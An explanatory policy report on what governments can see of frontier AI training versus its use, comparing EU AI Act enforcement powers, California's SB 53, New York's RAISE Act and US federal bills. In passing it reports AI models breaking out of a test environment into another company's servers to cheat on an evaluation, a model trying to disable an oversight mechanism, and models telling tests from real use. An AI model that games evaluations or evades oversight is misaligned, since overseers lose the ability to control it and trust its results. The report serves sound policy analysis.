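# What governments can see of frontier AI development, and why they see less of its use

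## How an AI model gets from training to use, and what a regulator can see

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A small number of companies train such models, and other businesses adapt them, build products on them and offer them to the public. For most of the technology's short history, governments knew roughly as much about this work as the companies chose to publish. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has had the power to demand documents and access to models. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. These measures apply mainly to the company that trains a model, rather than to the many businesses that handle it afterwards.

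The company that trains the original model is its developer, which the EU's AI Act calls a "provider". The Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they have their headquarters. A downstream developer modifies somebody else's model or builds a product on it. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses an AI system in its own work. Distributors, such as cloud companies, model-hosting sites and app stores, make models and products available to others. One company can hold several of these roles, as Google does when it trains models, rents out computing power and runs an app store.

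### Data and pretraining

A developer begins by collecting and cleaning huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, software runs this data through a neural network and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, until the model has learned the patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and several laws use it as a rough test of which models to cover.

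Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the field small. The research group Epoch AI searched company announcements, leaderboards and a public model repository and found 33 disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more by mid-2025, from about a dozen developers. The count is out of date, but the method shows what information outsiders have to work with. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extends such estimates to the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Outsiders can therefore tell fairly reliably who is able to train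 a frontier model, but they know much less about what those developers are currently training.

The contents of the training data are even harder to see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average score was 15% for properties of the training data and 26% for compute. The only compute indicator that most companies met was naming their compute provider, which nine did. IBM scored 100% on both subjects, so the other companies' limited disclosure is at least partly a choice. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and the commercial value of infrastructure plans as reasons for it.

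### Further training and testing

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then refine. They may train it further on a specialised dataset, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and they alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. The test results go to the developer's staff, some contractors and any outside testers the developer has given access.

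Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only two released enough code and prompts for anyone to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why companies publish more about capabilities than risks, which is that a high capability score sells the product, while a documented risk may turn up in a lawsuit. Developers don't see everything either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability.

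Outsiders normally see nothing of a test in progress, but in July 2026 the public learned of one because it spread to another company's servers. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, to cheat on their evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

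### Use inside the company

Developers use models inside their own companies before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. This is called internal deployment, and it involves only the developer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from customer use. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model may read the company's private code, write new code or start training runs, including runs that produce its successor.

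Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without relying on the developer's candour, because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals take it apart, but internal use produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot independently and reliably determine what internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. The California and New York laws now call for periodic summaries of risk from internal use, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives a fuller list of what companies could report.

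### Release

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it. They usually get access to a system, which combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems can also include a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers.

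Developers release models in two ways. Most keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a connection through which other companies' software sends requests and gets answers. The company that runs the service can log those requests and cut a customer off. Other developers choose an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. Five of the 13 companies in the index had released their flagship models this way. A hosting site can count the downloads, but the count does not show what happens to a copy afterwards. The download also does not include any filter that the developer ran on its own servers.

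Public information is most complete about a model's release. The 13 companies averaged 69% on disclosures in this area, and all of them published terms of use and a log of changes.

### Modification, products and everyday use

After a model's release, there are too many actors to count in practice. One business trains a general model further on radiological images, while another connects it to a customer-service chatbot. Hospitals, employers and schools then adopt the products. Bengio and colleagues put the number of users at at least 700 million people a week in early 2026, and Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate of 1.2 billion consumer users within three years.

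Information about use is plentiful, but it is scattered among developers, deployers and the people affected. A developer that hosts its own model sees the requests, but may not know that a request came from an employer sorting job applications, or what the employer did with the answer. The deployer knows this, while a rejected applicant may know only the rejection. IBM and Writer, the two most open companies in the index, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how heavily customers use their models and for what purposes. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which catalogues what private companies hold and outsiders lack in legal disputes, treats post-deployment logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice.

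Companies could share more usage data than they do. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that providers who host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, and Anthropic has published findings from a million conversations. But no company in the transparency index gave detailed statistics on the amount of use, and the average score for usage data was 25%. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI says it remains unknown how common other kinds of misuse are. Even developers can see little of how their open-weight models are used, which is one of several reasons why modified versions are hard to supervise.

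### Visibility and authority

Visibility and authority both limit what a government can do as a model moves from training to use. Visibility is what the government can reliably find out about the model, its maker and its use, and authority is what it can lawfully demand, forbid or punish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes "regulatory visibility" one of the goals of reporting and lists the legal authority to respond as a separate requirement for any government body that receives the reports.

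The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, can see some models before release but has no authority over them. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank review that runs to June 2026, makes clear that the federal scheme for early access is voluntary. CAISI may learn of a dangerous capability before the public does, but the scheme does not oblige the company to hold the model back. Other parts of the government do have powers of their own. In June 2026, an export-control directive barred people who are not US citizens from two Anthropic models.

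Kwon and Casper cite the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, as an example of authority without visibility. The bill would let regulators request code, training data and model weights. But regulators would already have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask if a model were used only internally.

The AI Office can demand documentation from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said the Office could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when these powers took effect.

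### Four things a regulator may want to know

Kolt and colleagues sort reportable information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. The first covers both training runs and usage statistics. Because different people hold these, they are worth separating, which gives four questions: whether a model exists, what it can do, how its maker safeguards it, and how people use it.

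A regulator has to know that a model exists before it can examine or act on it. Under Article 52 of the AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), once the Commission becomes aware of a model, it may designate it as posing systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, even if the developer never notified it. When journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission would not comment, so it is unclear whether it knew.

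Tests can show what a model is capable of, but the results apply only to the version tested. A helpful-only copy inside the company or a fine-tuned copy outside it may behave differently. Some safeguards are trained into the model and others are built into the surrounding system, so an official who examines only the weights will miss the second kind. A published list of safeguards is not evidence that they work. The developer can report how the model is used on its own servers. To learn about use elsewhere, a regulator has to ask deployers or wait for complaints.

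### Few makers, many users

The main difficulty for regulators is that AI use is spread over a vast number of businesses and people, while frontier development is concentrated in a few firms that an official can name. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. No regulator could send such requests to everyone who has modified an open-weight model.

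Supervision of use is also less advanced. National authorities enforce the EU's AI Act for most AI systems whose maker did not also train the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). 高 reported that only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. The Act's rules on high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. In the United States, the California and New York frontier laws place duties only on developers.

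*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) finds regulatory visibility lowest during development, which seems to conflict with the claim that governments see less of how AI is used. It maps 33 governance provisions onto the life of a model. Ten of the 11 that concern the early stages guide the developer's choices, while all 22 that concern later stages call for evidence such as logs and incident reports. The two findings are compatible. Development is more hidden by default because it happens inside a few buildings, while products are used far more widely. But a legal power to request information quickly makes development more visible, because there are only a few dozen companies to ask. It does much less to reveal use, where the evidence is scattered among millions of users, even if the law requires extensive record-keeping.

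People therefore disagree about where oversight should apply. Supporters of mandatory disclosure would require the few developers to report how they test and safeguard their models, so that governments and the public no longer depend on what companies volunteer. Supporters of inspection and approval doubt that a company's own account is enough, and want officials to examine the most capable models and block their release if necessary. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect developers to show officials more, and sooner, when the officials act as technical partners and have no power to punish them. Supporters of regulating uses would leave development largely alone and place the duties on whoever uses a model for a harmful or high-stakes purpose.

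## The case for mandatory disclosure by developers

A government needs to know what AI models can do and how their developers already manage the risks before it can decide which tests to require or which models to restrict. Developers hold most of that information, so supporters of mandatory disclosure want governments to require reporting first. Officials can impose this requirement before anyone has settled the harder technical questions, and the reports should help settle them.

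Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, set out an early version of this argument in 2024. They expected reports to alert governments and other developers to new risks, pressure careless companies, and help officials write better rules. They cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not deal with general-purpose models, as an example of regulators being caught off guard.

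Under the proposal, only governments would receive details of training runs and usage. Test results, descriptions of safeguards and reports of safety incidents would go to governments, independent experts, and other developers that filed their own reports. The incidents would include near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed.

Kolt and colleagues thought the scheme could work with or without a law, but the obstacles they list make a good case for a law. A company that reports on itself may help its rivals, damage its reputation and expose itself to lawsuits, and it has no assurance that competitors will do the same. For a voluntary scheme, they suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they keep reporting. A legal duty is simpler because it applies to every competitor. Companies would still fear lawsuits, though, and Kolt and colleagues warn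 that some might test less rigorously if they had to disclose what they found. They propose protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting.

### The California Report

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts how the state should govern the technology. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with an approach they call "trust but verify". They argue that developers, who understand their own technology best, should publish what they know, and that independent people should be able to check it.

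Bommasani and colleagues take some of their historical evidence from the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues think independent risk assessment could have given governments the evidence they needed.

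The comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI developers have published some unflattering findings about their own models. The California Report itself cites OpenAI's disclosure that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of runs of one test. But OpenAI chose to publish that result, and the argument for a legal duty is that the public should not have to depend on developers' willingness to publish such findings.

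Bommasani and colleagues also argue that disclosure would place little burden on companies. Developers already produce much of the information for internal use, and their competitors already know some of it. Because the industry's norms are still immature, they argue, companies could reveal much more without giving up security or commercial advantage. This argument is more convincing for summaries of test results than for specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The California group recommends reporting such weaknesses to the companies that can fix them before telling the public.

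Kolt and colleagues propose sending sensitive information to governments and selected experts. The California group more often prefers publication, because journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to notice harms, and governments have limited resources to look for them.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

A disclosure law would add little if companies already published enough. The transparency index that Wan and colleagues released in December 2025 suggests that most do not. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they compiled the reports from public documents and used an AI agent to find information they had missed. Each of the 100 indicators measures whether the company discloses a particular fact, with 34 covering the resources that went into the model, 30 the model and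 its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Even so, the average was only 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and the top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The best-known frontier developers were all in the middle or bottom group. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. The type of customer may matter too, since companies that sell mainly to businesses, as IBM does, generally scored higher. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of consumers may have more to lose from disclosure.

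The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Much of the sharp drop in 2025 may come from changes to the test, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. The companies' conduct is better evidence of a retreat from transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies, stopped publishing the training compute, energy use and carbon emissions that it had disclosed a year earlier.

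The index counts disclosures without checking whether they are true, and it gives a carbon emissions figure the same weight as a test for dangerous capabilities, so it is not a ranking of safety. But it does provide a baseline for the American state laws, because the researchers finished collecting information before any of those laws took effect.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, credited the governor's working group for the new disclosure provisions in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2026.

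The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Other laws deal with harms such as an employer's use of unfair hiring software.

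A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does if they have, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

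Any frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must include facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security. If they do, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

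**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the Act's narrow definition, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death, injury, or harm that the Act defines as catastrophic. The only incident that counts without any such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues wanted to collect would therefore go unreported.

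Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries give the state some information about internal deployment, which outsiders can otherwise barely see.

**Whistleblower protection.** Developers may not stop employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, or punish them for it. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear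 and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to file a required document or incident report, makes a materially false statement, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

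### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. They replace the original text and take effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, verified on 10 November 2026, still showed that date.

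The amended Act copies most of California's definitions and duties, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Safety frameworks must describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the California law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

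New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The state will have an official list of large developers, though not of their models. The office can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements.

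| Document | Recipient in California | Recipient in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | The public; the new office may consider requiring a copy |
| Transparency report | The public | The public |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, which must review it and may send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies | The new office, which must review it and may send it to other government bodies |
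| Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access | The new office, which must restrict access but may send it to other government bodies |
| Whistleblower's report | Attorney General, who may send it to the same bodies as an incident report | No equivalent |
| Ownership statement | No equivalent | The new office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |

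California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law expressly lets the receiving office inspect a developer or delay a release because of what a report contains, as the EU's AI Office and some proposed federal regulators could. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

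### Companies write the standards

Critics object that these laws hold developers to standards the developers wrote themselves. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it sets its danger thresholds, but does not specify where they should be. A company could set them so high that no model ever reached them and still comply, as long as it published its framework and followed it. It could also weaken the framework later, provided it published its reasons. Because the state can now penalise a company for breaking its promises, cautious lawyers have a reason to make those promises vague. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

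Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. Bommasani and colleagues say that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not exist. They point to building codes, which became extremely prescriptive through much trial and error. Published frameworks let officials and researchers compare how companies define danger, and having to publish changes makes it harder for companies to abandon a commitment quietly.

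The laws also give those commitments legal force. The California Report observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. Under SB 53, that breach is a violation. This is a real gain, but its value depends on what the company promised. The reply justifies starting with company-written frameworks while the science matures, but it weakens the longer a state goes without setting minimum standards of its own.

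### Nobody has to check the reports

The laws require no independent audit. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but if none did, it only has to say so. Bommasani and colleagues consider third-party assessment essential because outside researchers are far more numerous and diverse than a developer's own staff and have no commercial ties to it. They also recommend legal protection for these researchers, since many companies' terms of service forbid the necessary tests, but SB 53 does not provide it.

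The main reply is that the law now punishes lying. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not misrepresent whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which protects honest mistakes but gives a company room to defend an optimistic reading of its tests. The $1 million fine is also small, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest that counts as large. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim might hurt more, because companies worry so much about their reputations.

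A penalty deters lying only if the state has some chance of finding out, and without inspections the state will often depend on employees to report it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. However, Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff, explain that an older California statute protects every employee in the state who reports a violation of the law, and that a breach of a published framework now counts as one. An engineer outside the risk team is therefore protected when reporting a breach of the framework, but may not be when reporting a danger that the framework does not mention. SB 53's definition of a protected employee does not mention contractors, whom the California Report considered including.

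Honest reports also have limits. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers can disclose only what they know, and that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. The worry that disclosure duties discourage testing also applies to SB 53, which requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses such risks, and must follow that framework, but it decides how demanding the framework is. The Act does not include the protection from liability that Kolt and colleagues suggested.

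Supporters also expect the reports to build the knowledge that later rules will need. SB 53 asks California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the Act's main definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027. New York's office must include any amendments it recommends in its annual report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

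It is too early to know whether this will work, since California's first annual reports are not due until 2027. An early push to revise the law, SB 53, came from a public scandal rather than from those reports. OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law had not covered that incident.

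## The case for inspection and approval by government

The California and New York laws let officials read what a developer promises and reports. Supporters of inspection and approval think governments must also be able to test a model and keep it off the market.

Twenty organisations and five individuals made this case to the leaders of the US Senate in September 2026, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. They pointed to that summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and broke into other companies' systems, and complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency, but objected that these "reach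 only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. An official who has only the report cannot tell how hard the testers tried, or whether they tested the helpful-only version that staff use internally. If the official asks for more paperwork, it will still be the company's own account. Access to the model would let the official repeat the test, try a different one and compare the results with the report.

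Giving officials access to a model achieves little if they cannot act on a bad result. A developer that finds a dangerous capability has to weigh the danger against the revenue it would lose by delaying release and the chance that a rival will release first, while most of the people a mistake would hurt have no say. Drug regulation deals with a similar conflict of interest by letting manufacturers run most of the trials but leaving the final decision to a public authority.

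### Why some harms call for a check in advance

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late if nobody can undo it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers weak enforcement and AI companies' political influence reversible, but rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are technical advances that let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less training compute. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing such a model, and releasing autonomous models.

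Training a dangerous model is a problem even if the company never releases it, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Officials can find and watch buildings that hold tens of thousands of chips, but they would struggle to watch every small cluster. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the company deleted the model, its government might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy survived.

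A test just before release may therefore come too late for the most dangerous models. Barnett describes a stricter regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. For now, Barnett recommends less burdensome measures that would keep such a ban possible.

Even this regime would need constant revision. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. At the high end, it would take less than 3 × 10^22, far below the thresholds in current laws.

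The argument about irreversibility is hard to dispute, but it is less clear which models governments should stop. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to give substantial help in building a dangerous successor, and a very good coding model might qualify. Barnett recommends erring on the side of caution, because governments may not recognise the point of no return. That will persuade people who think the point may be near. Others will object that governments would give up large, certain benefits to avoid a risk that nobody can measure.

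### The EU's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and gives the Commission, acting mostly through the AI Office, increasingly intrusive ways to enforce them. It does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give the documents to the AI Office on request. They must also inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the duties to document the model for the AI Office and to inform companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk.

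Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its release, but the provider does not have to wait for a response.

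In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". It has held these talks with providers since August 2025, and most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. The Commission plans to continue the talks and to use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

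The lightest of those powers is the request for information under Article 91. The Commission does not need to suspect a violation to demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.

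In August 2026, the AI Office sent companies formal requests to describe their safety practices. A misleading answer can now lead to a fine, which was not possible during the previous year of informal dialogue. The recalls that a Commission spokesman mentioned in September would be a much more severe measure.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so only to check compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work, which partly makes up for the Office's small evaluation unit.

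Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine, so the request works much like an order. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Article does not set that condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but a company would probably challenge a recall that did not rest on an evaluation. The provider can also offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission can then make them binding.

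Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider, intentionally or negligently, breaks its duties, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The higher maximum of 7% or €35 million that some commentaries cite comes from Article 99 and applies to banned uses of AI.

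Officials learn more under this system than under the American state laws, and they can force a company to act. But the system mostly works after release. The Commission could make a provider switch off a model that runs on the provider's own servers, but a recall would not retrieve open weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### Three bills in Congress

American interest in an approval requirement has risen and fallen. In 2023, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI called for licensing powerful models, but the federal government later turned against regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws. In its letter, sent two days after that report, the coalition urged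 senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

Three later proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for Transformer, an AI policy publication.

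| Bill | Who tests the model | What it must satisfy | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | By blocking a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The conditions for approval | By withholding approval, without which the developer cannot release the model |
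| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that the government sets | By a decision of the Commerce Secretary, including emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version.

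The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how private verification could work. An organisation applying to be a verifier would send the Commerce Department a plan describing its proposed tests and methods. The department would license it only if the plan was adequate and the organisation was independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would assess the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would still need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it.

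Under this version, the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but the verifiers would propose the methods for judging whether a developer had reduced its risks enough. The bill defined risks as reduced enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. That principle is reasonable but difficult to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a particular model will contribute to a catastrophe. Two competent verifiers could disagree, and a developer would have an incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

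The July bill also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It included theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody was harmed.

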